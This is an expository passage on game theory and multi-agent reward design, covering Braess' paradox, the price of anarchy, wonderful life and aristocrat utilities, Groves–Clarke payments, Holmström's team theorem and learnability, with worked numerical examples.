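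This effect, in which a new link raises the travel cost at equilibrium, is called Braess' paradox. It can occur even when no traveller is mistaken about anything. If the travellers went back to the original split, all six would save 9 and the total cost would fall by 54. Since the system is weakly trivial, $G$ must rise when everyone gains like this. But to restore that split, the two travellers on the new road would have to leave it together, one for each old route, and each could then save 2 by going back alone.

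Braess treated traffic as a continuous flow, so one driver adds no noticeable load. With three units of flow on each old route, a driver who switches to the empty new road cuts their travel time from 83 to 30 + 10 + 30 = 70. Switching saves more than in the version with six whole travellers, but the equilibrium is the same, with two units on each route and a travel time of 92.

Whether the new road makes trips longer depends on the amount of traffic. With two units, Braess and colleagues find that everyone should take the new route, for a travel time of 52, and selfish drivers do. With 20 units, nobody uses the new road, and the travel time is 160 with or without it. Solving for the equilibrium at other volumes shows that the new road increases travel time when traffic is between about 2.6 and 8.9 units. Below that range it shortens trips, and above it the roads leading to and from the new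 road are too crowded for drivers to gain by using it.

Braess chose to have the designer minimize the longest travel time that any driver faces, though he noted that the average would serve nearly as well. In a footnote, he asked whether anyone can be required to accept a long drive to lower the average. The choice of measure makes no difference in his example, because the even split has both the lowest total travel time and the lowest maximum.

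### The prisoner's dilemma and the tragedy of the commons

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two prisoners separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get longer sentences if both confess than if both stay silent. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) describes Braess' network as having a similar structure. For the two travellers who switched, the match is exact. Keep the other four where they are, and let one traveller choose between the upper route and the new one while the other chooses between the lower route and the new one:

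| First traveller | Second traveller | First's cost | Second's cost | Total for all six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old route | Old route | 83 | 83 | 498 |
| New route | Old route | 81 | 93 | 524 |
| Old route | New route | 93 | 81 | 524 |
| New route | New route | 92 | 92 | 552 |

Each traveller saves either 2 or 1 by taking the new route, depending on what the other does. Predicting each other correctly would not prevent the loss, because a traveller who knew for certain what the other was about to do would still take the new route. When both take it, the total is the worst of the four possible outcomes. This fits Wolpert and Tumer's warning that greedy agents in a weakly trivial system can end up at a minimum of $G$.

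The dilemma leaves out the four bystanders, who together lose twice as much as the two players do. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) is mainly about bystanders. Hardin imagines a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the proceeds, worth nearly +1, but all the herdsmen share the loss from the extra grazing, so he bears only a fraction of −1. Each therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

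The group's loss depends on how many people share the damage. Suppose $n$ herdsmen share it equally, and an extra animal is worth 1 to its owner but does $d$ damage in total. The owner gains $1 - d/n$ and the group gains $1 - d$, so for any $d$ between 1 and $n$, the owner benefits and the total falls. With 20 herdsmen and $d = 3$, the owner gains 0.85 while the group loses 2. If the damage per animal grows as the pasture fills up, the herdsmen stop only when another animal would do 20 times as much harm as it is worth. Hardin's argument needs the damage to grow in this way, because he puts the animal's worth to its owner at nearly 1 and the total damage at 1, which means the group roughly breaks even.

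Hardin's herdsmen have no rules about who may graze what. The encyclopaedia article *Tragedy of the commons* reports that Elinor Ostrom received a Nobel prize in 2009 for showing that communities with regulated access to a shared resource often manage it without collapse. Her cases are consistent with the algebra, because such rules change what a herdsman gains by adding another animal. Hardin recommended taxes and parking meters, which work the same way.

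### How large the loss can be

Selfish routing gives the six travellers a total delay of 552 instead of 498, about 11% more than necessary. The two routers lose 8 milliseconds instead of 7, about 14% more. The price of anarchy measures this excess for a whole class of systems. It is the total at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. Roughgarden and Tardos proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (2001) that this ratio is at most 4/3 when the delay on every road has the form $ax + b$, with $a$ and $b$ not negative. The network can have any size and shape, but each driver must be a negligible part of the traffic.

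The simplest network that reaches this limit has two parallel roads and goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. One unit of traffic has to get from one town to another. The first road always takes an hour. The second takes $x$ hours when a fraction $x$ of the traffic is on it. The second road never takes longer than the first, so at equilibrium everyone uses it, each trip takes an hour, and the total is 1.

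Now suppose a planner puts only a fraction $x$ on the second road. The total is

$$x \cdot x + (1 - x) \cdot 1 = 1 - x + x^2,$$

which is lowest at $x = 1/2$, where it equals 3/4. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. Under the planner's arrangement, half the drivers take half an hour and the rest take an hour, as they did before. Nobody is worse off than at equilibrium, but the drivers on the slow road have no reason to stay there.

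The drivers go wrong because the share of the added delay that they count differs between the two roads. On the second road, one more unit of traffic adds $2x$ to the total delay, with $x$ falling on the newcomers and $x$ on everyone else. A newcomer thus counts half of the added delay. On the first road, a newcomer slows nobody down and counts all of it. If every delay were proportional to load, with $b = 0$ throughout, drivers would count exactly half of the added delay on every road and would rank routes as the planner does. Roughgarden and Tardos confirm that selfish routing is optimal in that case.

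Roughgarden and Tardos prove that linear delays can never do more damage than this by building up the traffic in two halves. Suppose all the traffic has the same start and destination, and let $C$ be the total delay at equilibrium and $L$ each driver's delay.

The first step is to halve the equilibrium traffic on every road. On a road with delay $ax + b$, a little extra traffic raises the total delay at a rate of $2ax + b$. At half the equilibrium load, this rate equals the road's delay at equilibrium. Every route in use therefore has the same rate, $L$, and no other route has a lower one, so the halved pattern carries half the traffic with the least total delay. That total is at least $C/4$, because halving the load on a road divides the product of load and delay by at most four.

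Adding the other half of the traffic then costs at least $L$ per unit, even if the planner reroutes the first half, because the rate of added cost only grows as roads fill up. Half the traffic at $L$ per unit comes to $C/2$. Any way of carrying all the traffic therefore costs at least $C/4 + C/2 = 3C/4$, so $C$ is at most 4/3 of the optimum.

Both steps hold with equality on Pigou's roads. Half the traffic takes the second road and adds 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 to the total delay, and the other half takes the first road and adds 1/2. Braess' network can also reach the limit. In Roughgarden and Tardos's version, the delay is $x$ on the roads where it was $10x$, a constant 1 on the roads where it was $50 + x$, and zero on the new road. Opening the new road then raises the delay for one unit of traffic from 3/2 to 2.

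The guarantee of 4/3 depends on delays not rising too steeply with traffic. If the second road in Pigou's example takes $x^4$ hours, everyone still uses it and the total is still 1. A planner would leave about 67% of the traffic there, which cuts the delay on that road from an hour to 12 minutes. The total falls to about 0.465, so the ratio is now 2.15. This matters in practice because a standard formula for road delay, from the US Bureau of Public Roads, often includes the fourth power of traffic. *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (2025) gives 2.151 as the upper limit for networks that use this formula with the fourth power.

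Delay functions with higher powers of traffic can make the ratio arbitrarily large. So can delays that approach infinity as a road nears capacity, as the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) points out. Even in these cases, Roughgarden and Tardos show that the equilibrium total is no higher than the lowest total for carrying twice as much traffic, provided the delay functions are continuous and never fall as traffic grows. A planner could therefore match or beat central control of the old network by making the roads fast enough, though that may cost much more than a toll.

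These theorems don't apply to the six travellers, because each of them is a sixth of the traffic. With linear delays, the limit is 2.5 instead of 4/3 when a finite number of travellers each add one unit of load and take a single route.

### Evidence from simulated and real networks

These limits describe the worst possible network. Two studies from 2026 look at how often a new road would do harm, and both find few cases. Lu and Miller (2026), in *Braess' Paradox in Uniform Affine Grid Networks*, consider rectangular street grids in which all traffic goes from one corner to the opposite one. Every street is one-way towards the destination and has the same delay function. They add one road between two junctions and work out exactly which such roads could raise total travel time for some choice of delays.

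No extra road can raise the equilibrium total in a square grid smaller than 7 by 7 blocks. Among all grids up to 100 by 100, the share of extra roads that raise it peaks at about 4%, in grids roughly twice as long as they are wide. Lu and Miller also lower the limit on the increase. On large square grids, the equilibrium total after the road opens is at most about 1.21 times the total before, and the limit approaches 4/3 only on long, thin grids.

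Moreira and Zverovich (2026), in *Hierarchical Traffic Networks*, keep Braess' five roads but give each one a class, from motorway down to local road, that sets its travel time when empty and how quickly it clogs. They drew ten million random networks for each of 35 combinations of assumptions and counted those in which some amount of traffic would produce the paradox. The share was below 1% for every combination. It rose to nearly 3% in a further test, where lower-class roads were much slower when empty but only slightly quicker to clog.

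Moreira and Zverovich warn against reading these figures as the frequency of the paradox on real roads. Their caution is justified because a city contains a huge number of small sub-networks, and a planner can add or close several roads at once. They cite a 2006 proof by Valiant and Roughgarden that, in a large random network, there is very probably some pattern of demand under which removing some set of roads would cut everyone's travel time by a constant factor. So harmful combinations of roads may be common even if few single roads are harmful.

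Both studies fix the number of travellers, but Levinson (2026), in *Braess's Paradox Implies Reduced Demand*, lets people stay at home when travel becomes too costly. He uses Braess' original roads and a demand curve on which willingness to pay falls as trips increase. In his main case, the new road raises the cost of a trip from 70.14 to 80.00 and cuts travel from 3.66 units to 3.33. Across 143 demand curves, the road raised the cost in 97 cases and lowered it in 46. The paradox can therefore still occur when demand responds to cost, but the proportion depends on which curves Levinson chose, so it is weak evidence of how common the effect is.

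Physical systems demonstrate the paradox most clearly. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a device by Cohen and Horowitz in which a weight hangs from two springs joined by a taut string, with slack strings alongside. Cutting the taut string makes the weight rise. Moreira and Zverovich report that Schäfer and colleagues (2022) produced the paradox in a laboratory power grid and showed in detailed simulations that planned extensions to the German high-voltage grid could also cause it. Because springs and currents make no choices, these results confirm the arithmetic of networks at equilibrium but don't test how drivers behave.

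The evidence from actual roads is thinner. The best-known case, which John Murchland reported in 1970, is Stuttgart, where major road investments in the city centre failed to bring the expected improvement until the city closed a cross-street. *TraSculptor* (2025), which presents a planning tool for road networks, adds Seoul and New York, but relies on a Wikipedia page for all three cities.

Traffic may speed up after a road closure because drivers' route choices had been slowing it down, or because people made fewer trips for some other reason. Based on Levinson's model, the number of trips may help distinguish these explanations. If closing the road undoes a Braess effect, travel becomes faster and the number of trips should rise. If traffic speeds up while trips fall, something else has probably changed, such as the bus service.

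## How factored utilities are built

The simplest factored design is the team game, in which every agent's private utility is $G$ itself. In a team game, each of the six travellers in Braess' network would try to lower the total cost of all six trips. With three people on each old route, one traveller switching to the new road would raise that total from 498 to 524, so nobody would switch.

To run a team game, the designer must send $G$ to every agent. Wolpert and Tumer point out that each router in a data network would need to know the throughput of the whole network at every time step, which is usually impractical. More refined designs subtract from $G$ a term that the agent cannot influence.

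### The difference utility

A difference utility has the form

$$g_i(z) = G(z) - D_i(z_{-i}),$$

where $z_{-i}$ is everything that agent $i$'s move cannot change, and $D_i$ can be any function of it. The proof that this is factored takes one line. If only agent $i$ changes its move, $D_i$ stays the same, so

$$g_i(z') - g_i(z) = G(z') - G(z).$$

The two utilities change by the same amount, and therefore in the same direction.

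The team game is the special case $D_i = 0$. Since $D_i$ never affects which of two moves agent $i$ prefers, the designer can choose it for other reasons, such as making $g_i$ easier to compute or learn from. If the utilities are real payments, $D_i$ also determines how much money each agent ends up with.

### The wonderful life utility

Wolpert and Tumer's first choice for $D_i$ was the value that $G$ would have if some fixed action $c_i$ replaced agent $i$'s action. They call the replacement "clamping", and the result is the wonderful life utility:

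$$WLU_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i}, c_i).$$

The fixed action is often "absent", so the WLU is the agent's contribution compared with not being there. The name comes from Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, whose hero sees what his town would have become if he had never been born. In the film everyone else's life changes too, whereas clamping leaves the other agents' actions as they were. The clamped state may be one that the system could never reach. Wolpert and colleagues count this as a strength, because the designer never has to work out how the system would have developed without the agent.

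*Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer and Agogino, 2002) gives an example with two agents and two tokens, worth 5 and 10. $G$ is the total value collected. Agent 2 can take the 10 on its first step, but agent 1 is about to pass over the same square. If agent 2 takes the 10, its WLU is 0, because agent 1 would have collected it anyway. If agent 2 goes for the 5 instead, its WLU is 5 and $G$ rises from 10 to 15. When each agent is rewarded only for the tokens it picks up itself, agent 2 takes the 10 and $G$ is only 10.

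In the six-traveller example, suppose one of the three travellers on the upper route is thinking of switching to the new road. If this traveller were absent and the other five stayed where they are, two people would use the upper route at a cost of 72 each and three would use the lower route at 83 each, for a total of 393. Utility is minus cost, so the traveller's WLU is −498 + 393 = −105 for staying and −524 + 393 = −131 for switching, or charges of 105 and 131.

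| Route taken | Own cost | Cost imposed on the other five | Charge (minus WLU) | Total cost for all six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upper | 83 | 22 | 105 | 498 |
| New | 81 | 50 | 131 | 524 |
| Lower | 94 | 33 | 127 | 520 |

Switching would save the traveller 2 in travel cost but raise the charge by 26, exactly as much as the total would rise. The charge for staying is 105, the traveller's own cost of 83 plus a toll of 22, because each of the two others on the upper route would save 11 if this traveller were absent. The toll on the new road would be 50, or 10 for each of the other five travellers.

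### The aristocrat utility

"Absent" is only one possible comparison. The aristocrat utility compares what the agent did with what it does on average:

$$AU_i(z) = G(z) - \sum_a p_i(a)\, G(z_{-i}, a),$$

where $p_i(a)$ is the probability that agent $i$ chooses action $a$. In Wolpert and Tumer's derivation, this is roughly the difference utility that best separates the agent's own effect from everyone else's.

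If the traveller picks each of the three routes with probability 1/3 while the other five travellers keep their routes, the average total cost is (498 + 524 + 520)/3 = 514. Subtracting each route's total cost from this average gives an AU of 16 for the upper route, −10 for the new one and −6 for the lower one. These values differ from each other by the same amounts as the WLUs.

But a traveller who learns from these scores will stop choosing at random. Once the traveller takes the upper route 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the average cost is 502.8 and the three AUs become 4.8, −21.2 and −17.2. Adopting the utility has changed the probabilities that define it, so the adopted function is no longer the AU. Wolpert and Tumer call this the self-consistency problem.

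Updating the average as the traveller learns does not fully solve the problem. A learner that scored the new road at −10 early on and the lower route at −17.2 later would rank the new road higher, although the new road is worse for $G$. And if the average always uses the current probabilities, the traveller's expected AU is zero whatever those probabilities are, so expected AU gives no reason to prefer one policy to another.

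The designer can avoid this by fixing the probabilities in advance, for instance by treating every action as equally likely. The subtracted term then does not depend on the agent's policy, so the utility is factored even if the agent chooses actions with very different probabilities.

Another way to avoid the self-consistency problem is to change the learning method. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) attributes the problem to learners that store a value for each action. Its method, COMA, subtracts an average over the agent's current policy, as AU does, but uses the result to adjust the action probabilities directly. Because the probabilities add up to 1, their adjustments add up to zero, so subtracting the same number from every action's score doesn't change the expected adjustment.

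Wolpert and Tumer mostly used a simpler approach, WLU with the agent clamped to its average action. For the traveller, that means putting a third of a person on each route. A real traveller can't be divided this way, but the cost formulas still work and give a total of about 508.9.

| Route taken | WLU, clamped to "absent" | WLU, clamped to the average action | AU, equal probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
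| Upper | −105 | 10.9 | 16 |
| New | −131 | −15.1 | −10 |
| Lower | −127 | −11.1 | −6 |

The average clamp comes close to AU because 508.9 is close to 514. The two would be equal if $G$ at the average action equaled the average of $G$. This is true when $G$ is linear in the agent's action and roughly true when $G$ is smooth. The designer must also make sure that $G$ is defined for fractional actions, since some world utilities are not.

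Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* compares different clamps on a version of the El Farol bar problem, a puzzle about crowding. Each week, each of 60 agents chooses which nights to go to a bar. A night with $x$ people contributes $x e^{-x/c}$ to $G$. This contribution is highest when $x = c$ and is small when the night is empty or crowded. If each agent attends one night and $c = 3$, the third person to come on a night adds about 0.08 to $G$ and the fourth takes away about 0.05. Those changes are the agents' WLUs when the clamp is "absent".

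Clamping to the average action did well whether agents attended one night a week or six. Clamping to "absent" was somewhat worse, and the gap widened slightly as agents attended more nights. Clamping to "attend every night" did badly when agents attended only a few nights, but nearly matched the average action at six. All three utilities are factored, so the differences come from how well the agents learned. The average clamp did best even though Wolpert and Tumer used the same uniform average for every agent, which poorly describes agents that have settled on favourite nights.

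However, an agent can compute the "absent" WLU from only the attendance on the nights it went, because every other night's contribution cancels. The average clamp requires the attendance on all seven nights, as does the team game. Tumer and Agogino also found the average clamp clearly better in one token-collecting task with 100 agents, but both clamps did well when the tokens were scattered randomly. "Absent" is probably the better default when communication is difficult.

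Some evidence suggests that the full AU can be worth the extra effort. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert gave each agent one faulty measuring device to include or leave out, to minimise the average error of the chosen devices. After 200 steps, agents using AU had the smallest error. With 1,000 devices, their error was about a twentieth of that from a simple search, and only AU improved faster than random selection as the number of devices grew. The runs were short, though, which favours methods that learn quickly.

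### Tolls, taxes and truthful reports

The toll of 22 has a long history in economics as a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm an action does to others. It is named after Arthur Pigou, who also described the two parallel roads. Under the planner's even split, a driver on the second road slows the others by half an hour in total, so the toll is worth half an hour. The trip and the toll together are then worth an hour, the same as the trip on the first road, so no driver has a reason to switch roads.

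Wolpert and Tumer regard tolls as a special case of their approach. A toll adds a term to an agent's existing goal, whereas they would replace the goal, and the new one need not include the agent's own travel time as a separate term. For a traveller who cares only about cost, a toll of 22 and a WLU of −105 have the same effect.

The toll operator must know what delay costs each driver, and people may have reasons to misstate it. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, dealt with this problem for a company whose head office divides a scarce resource among its divisions. Only the division managers know how productive their divisions are, and a manager who keeps the division's profit can gain by exaggerating. Groves has the head office pay each manager the profit it expects all the other parts of the company to make, minus a constant. In symbols, if $v_j$ is the payoff of part $j$, manager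 $i$ receives

$$v_i + E\Big[\sum_{j \ne i} v_j\Big] - A_i.$$

The first two terms add up to the expected payoff of the whole company, so each manager has a difference utility with the constant $A_i$ as the subtracted term. If a manager exaggerates and gets more of the resource, the manager's own division gains, but the payment falls by the amount the other divisions are expected to lose. That loss is larger than the gain if the head office was dividing the resource in the best way. Each manager therefore does best by being honest, provided the other managers are honest too and no manager's private information gives clues about another's.

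Edward Clarke's version, from around the same time, replaces the constant with the best total the others could reach if agent $i$ were absent. Each agent then pays for the loss its presence causes the others. If one traveller on the upper route were absent, the other five would pay a total of 393 instead of 415. The difference, 22, equals the WLU toll.

The two figures agree because the other five are already in the best arrangement for five people. Clarke's rule rearranges the others after removing the agent, whereas WLU leaves them where they are. If the six were at the selfish equilibrium, with two on each route, removing one from the upper route would leave a total of 429 under WLU but 393 under Clarke's rule.

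A designer who writes the private utilities, as with the two routers, doesn't need the agents to report truthfully. The utilities can also be numbers in a learning program, with no money changing hands. Tumer and Agogino add that WLU works with any clamp, including clamps that can't be read as a payment for harm. Groves' own main example divides a limited resource, so they overstate the case when they say his mechanism is restricted to goods like a lighthouse, which one person can use without leaving less for others.

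### When the payments have to add up

By symmetry, each of the six travellers at the even split faces a charge of 105. The charges add up to 630, which exceeds the total cost of 498 by 132, or six tolls of 22. In the token example, the WLUs add up to less than $G$. If agent 2 takes the 10, both agents have a WLU of 0, although $G$ is 10.

For software this makes no difference. Groves similarly notes that if his managers' payments are only "success indicators", they don't need to add up to any set share of the company's profit. But if the payments are wages, someone has to cover a shortfall or keep a surplus.

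*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out a theorem that Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 and fills in the proof. Each of $n$ team members chooses an effort $a_i$ and bears its cost, $v_i(a_i)$. Together they produce an output worth $x$. Nobody can observe individual efforts, so each member's pay, $s_i(x)$, can depend only on the output, and the payments must add up to exactly $x$. The global objective is $G = x - \sum_i v_i(a_i)$. Holmström proved that with two or more members, no such pay rule makes the efforts that maximise $G$ a Nash equilibrium.

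At the best efforts, a little more work by any member costs that member exactly as much as it adds to output. When pay changes smoothly with output, a member who bears that whole cost will choose the best effort only if their pay rises by the whole of the extra output, so $s_i'(x) = 1$ for everyone. But the payments add up to $x$, so their rates of change must add up to 1, which is impossible if two or more members each have a rate of 1.

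The problem remains even if the rule has jumps. Suppose output falls slightly, by $\varepsilon$. Any of the $n$ members could have caused this by slacking, and whoever did it saved about $\varepsilon$ in effort. Since nobody can tell who it was, the rule must cut every member's pay by about $\varepsilon$ to deter them all. These cuts total about $n\varepsilon$, although output fell by only $\varepsilon$.

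For example, suppose two people produce $x = a_1 + a_2$, where $a_i$ is each person's effort and has a cost of $a_i^2/2$. $G$ is highest when each puts in an effort of 1, which gives an output of 2 and $G = 1$. If they split the output equally, each receives half of what an extra bit of work produces and stops at an effort of 1/2. Output is then 1 and $G$ is 0.75.

Paying each of the two members $x - 1$, where $x$ is the output, corrects the incentives. Each member's utility, pay minus own effort cost, is then $G$ minus a term that depends only on the other's effort, so it is a difference utility. At the best efforts, the two payments add up to 2, which is exactly the output. But if output drops to 1.9, they add up to 1.8, and an outsider has to keep the remaining 0.1.

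Border describes another rule, which gives every member a bonus if output reaches the target and nothing otherwise. In the example, a bonus of 0.9 each covers an effort cost of 0.5 and leaves 0.2 of the output unspent. The rule makes the best efforts an equilibrium, but it is not factored. If both people are idle and one raises their effort to 1/2, $G$ rises by 0.375 but that person loses 0.125. Both staying idle is also an equilibrium.

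The theorem applies less well outside this setting. It assumes that members bear private costs. Software agents with no costs of their own could each receive $G/n$, which is factored and adds up to $G$. The theorem also assumes that only the total output is visible, whereas a toll operator can see who takes which road. Suppose the operator returns the toll money in equal shares. With traffic split evenly, everyone pays 22 and gets 22 back, for a net cost of 83. A traveller who switched to the new road would face a charge of 131 and get back about 31, leaving a net cost of about 100. The payments add up to the true total cost, and nobody gains by switching.

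Rasmusen (1987) showed that the theorem need not hold when team members are risk-averse. If output falls short, the team could fine one member at random and share the fine among the rest. No money leaves the team, but the risk of being fined matters more to a risk-averse member than the chance of receiving a share of someone else's fine.

### Computing or estimating the subtracted term

To compute a WLU exactly, a designer needs the formula for $G$, the actual behaviour of the system, and a reasonable idea of which parts of it the agent affects, but does not need to know the dynamics. This is much less than a full model, but often more than an individual agent has. Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues (2016), in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, note that agents rarely know what all the others are doing, and may receive the value of $G$ without knowing its formula.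 If the designer can find $G$ only by running a simulator, computing each agent's WLU takes one extra run, and computing its AU takes one for every action the agent did not take.

Earlier work on air traffic control trained neural networks to predict $G$, but the designers needed expert knowledge of air traffic and information about the whole system. Colby and colleagues use only what an agent in a team game already has:

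1. Each agent observes its own state $s_i$, takes an action $a_i$, and receives the broadcast value of $G$.
2. The agent updates its own estimate $\hat G_i(s_i, a_i)$ of the $G$ that usually follows that state and action. When there are no states to track, this is a running average for each action.
3. The agent looks up its estimate for a fixed default state and action, and learns from $\hat D_i = G - \hat G_i(\text{default})$.

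Colby, Curran and colleagues (2014) tested the idea in *Approximating Difference Evaluations with Local Knowledge*, using simulated rovers that observe points of interest. Only the closest observation of each point counts towards $G$, so two rovers at the same point waste effort.

| | 10 rovers | 100 rovers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance relative to the exact difference utility | 88% | 79% |
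| Improvement over the team game | 23% | 49% |
| Reduction in information needed | 90% | 99% |

In the 2016 paper, Colby and colleagues report up to 98% of the exact utility's performance.

These results are encouraging, but $\hat G_i(\text{default})$ can't cancel the effect of what the other agents happen to do at one step, as the exact term in a true WLU largely does. The default state and action are fixed, so $\hat G_i(\text{default})$ changes only as the agent learns, and it can follow only slow changes in the other agents' behaviour. It is therefore not obvious why the estimated WLU beats the team game by so much.

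The utility computed from this estimate is not exactly factored either, because the agent updates the estimate before subtracting it from $G$. Suppose the running average for the default action is 10, and each update moves it a tenth of the way towards the latest $G$. If the agent takes the default action and $G$ is 20, the average rises to 11 and the agent's score is 9. If it takes another action and $G$ is 19.5, the average stays at 10 and the score is 9.5. The agent therefore scores higher with the action that gives the lower $G$. Subtracting the old average and updating it afterwards would remove this particular error.

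Researchers also use counterfactual terms for purposes other than raising $G$ directly. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) uses the agent's own previous observation as the default. The reward compares two likelihoods of the team's joint observation, one with the agent's new observation and one with its old one, both given what the others observe. This has the form of a clamped difference, but it compares likelihoods instead of values of $G$. The one-line proof therefore does not apply, and an agent can raise this reward while lowering $G$.

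## Why factored utilities can still be hard to learn

An agent that knew everything about the system would make the same choices under $G$, the WLU or any other factored utility, because they all rank its actions in the same order. A learning agent knows only which actions it has tried and what reward followed. When other agents cause most of the variation in that reward, the agent may need thousands of trials to find out which of its actions is better.

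### One agent's effect among many

Suppose each of $N$ agents either adds 1 to $G$ or adds nothing, and all of them start out choosing at random. Adding 1 is always better, but the other agents' total varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N-1}/2$. With 101 agents, that is five times the effect of an agent's own choice.

An agent that receives $G$ can average over many trials to estimate the difference between its actions. By a common rule of thumb, a difference counts as real once it is twice its standard error, the typical error in estimating it. Reaching that threshold takes about $2(N-1)$ trials of each action, or 200 with 101 agents and 20,000 with 10,001. If the agent instead receives its WLU, with "absent" as the clamp, the others' total cancels and the reward is exactly 1 or 0, so one trial of each action is enough.

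This arithmetic understates the difficulty of a team game because it assumes that the other agents keep choosing at random. Real agents adjust their behaviour as they learn, so the averages each agent is trying to estimate keep changing.

Yang and Liu (2026) describe the same problem in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, where they call it cross-agent noise. They find that under a shared reward, the variance of the usual learning signal grows in proportion to $N$, as it does in the example. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) cites a 2005 result by Bagnell and Ng that the amount of experience needed to learn from a global reward can grow with the number of agents, whatever the algorithm.

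*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports results for small teams of language models. One of its training signals estimates how the team's result would change without a given agent, much as the WLU does. For one role in the team, this signal's noise was 0.41 times that of the shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine. In teams of nine, models trained on it did better than those trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. In teams of three, a related signal brought no improvement even though it was less noisy than the shared reward, so $G$ itself may be good enough for very small teams.

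### Learnability

Wolpert and Tumer measure the problem with a ratio of signal to noise that they call learnability. Write $z_i$ for agent $i$'s own state and $z_{-i}$ for the other agents' states. The learnability of a utility $U$ for agent $i$ is

$$\Lambda_i(U) = \frac{\text{average of } |U(z_i', z_{-i}) - U(z_i, z_{-i})|}{\text{average of } |U(z_i, z_{-i}') - U(z_i, z_{-i})|}.$$

The numerator is the signal, or how much $U$ changes when agent $i$ changes its action and the other agents keep theirs fixed. The denominator is the noise, or how much $U$ changes when the other agents change their actions and agent $i$ keeps its own fixed.

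In the 101-agent example, suppose that exactly 50 of the other 100 agents are adding 1. If agent $i$ tosses a coin to choose again, $G$ changes by 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5. If the other 100 all toss coins instead, $G$ changes by about 4 on average. The learnability of $G$ is therefore about 1/8. With 10,001 agents, it is about 1/80. The WLU has no noise in this example, so its learnability is infinite.

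Multiplying a utility by a constant changes signal and noise by the same factor, and adding a constant changes neither. So giving every agent $10G$, or $G$ minus a fixed number, doesn't improve the signal-to-noise ratio. Subtracting a term from $G$ reduces the noise only if the term rises and falls with $G$ as the other agents' actions change.

The WLU's subtracted term usually does this. For small changes, Wolpert and Tumer replace the averages with rates of change. Agent $i$'s action has no effect on the clamped term, so the signal is the same for the WLU as for $G$, and the ratio of their learnabilities depends only on the noise:

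$$\frac{\lambda_i(WLU_i)}{\lambda_i(G)} = \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_{-i}}\right\|}{\left\|\dfrac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_{-i}} - \dfrac{\partial G(z_{-i}, c_i)}{\partial z_{-i}}\right\|}.$$

The double bars give the length of a vector, which here lists the other agents' effects. The ratio is large when those effects are nearly the same whether or not agent $i$ is clamped. In Wolpert and Tumer's example, the effect of Jane Smith's work in Los Angeles on the American economy hardly depends on what John Doe does in Peoria, Illinois, so changes in her work almost cancel out of his WLU. The remaining noise comes from people whose effect on $G$ does depend on him, such as drivers on the same road.

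Learnability is only a guide to how well an agent will do. Wolpert and Tumer adopted it because an agent's intelligence (the percentile rank of its move) is hard to predict without knowing the details of its learning program. Learnability leaves out other difficulties, such as having too many possible actions to try. In *Optimal Payoff Functions*, Wolpert and Tumer use an inverted version of the ratio, called opacity, and prove that it limits an agent's expected intelligence. Low opacity is necessary for consistently good choices but does not guarantee them.

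The ratio also doesn't measure whether the agent's effect is consistent. Let $x$ and $y$ each be −1 or 1, and compare $G = x + y$ with $G = xy$. In both cases, flipping either variable changes $G$ by 2, so the learnability of $G$ is 1. Suppose one agent chooses $x$ and the other chooses $y$ by tossing a coin. Under $G = x + y$, the first agent gets 2 more on average by picking 1. Under $G = xy$, both of its choices average zero, so no number of trials will show it which is better. *Improving Search Algorithms*, by Wolpert and colleagues, uses a version of learnability that compares the difference between two moves' average utilities with the variance, which is closer to what a learner has to work out.

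### When learnability and factoredness conflict

A utility is perfectly learnable if it depends only on the agent's own state, because other agents then add no noise. Wolpert and Tumer use $G = xy$ to show that such a utility may not be factored. If the agent that chooses $x$ has $x$ itself as its private utility, switching from −1 to 1 raises that utility but lowers $G$ when $y$ is negative.

| $y$ | Change in private utility | Change in $G$ |
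| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | from −1 to 1 | from −1 to 1 |
| −1 | from −1 to 1 | from 1 to −1 |

The same gain for the agent raises $G$ by 2 if $y$ is positive and lowers it by 2 if $y$ is negative. No other utility that depends on $x$ alone is factored either. One that favours $x = -1$ is wrong when $y$ is 1, and one that favours neither value of $x$ breaks the condition on ties.

Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, give a formula for the degree of factoredness at a single joint state:

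$$F_i(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z'} u\big[(g_i(z) - g_i(z'))\,(G(z) - G(z'))\big],$$

where $z'$ runs over $n$ joint states that differ from $z$ only in agent $i$'s state, and $u$ is 1 when its argument is positive and 0 otherwise. In the example there is only one alternative, which scores 1 when $y$ is 1 and 0 when $y$ is −1. Averaged over the four joint states, the degree of factoredness is one half, so the utility is right no more often than a coin toss.

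The formula counts ties as failures, so even $G$ itself scores less than 1 as a private utility if some of an agent's moves leave $G$ unchanged. Agogino and Tumer, however, give $G$ as an example of a utility that always scores 1. The ties matter for a robot far from anything of interest, because its small movements may not affect $G$.

A utility with a low degree of factoredness can still be usable, because the degree depends on what the other agents usually do. If $y$ is 1 nine times out of ten, the private utility $x$ has a degree of factoredness of 0.9. The agent quickly settles on 1, and $G$ averages 0.8 out of a possible 1.

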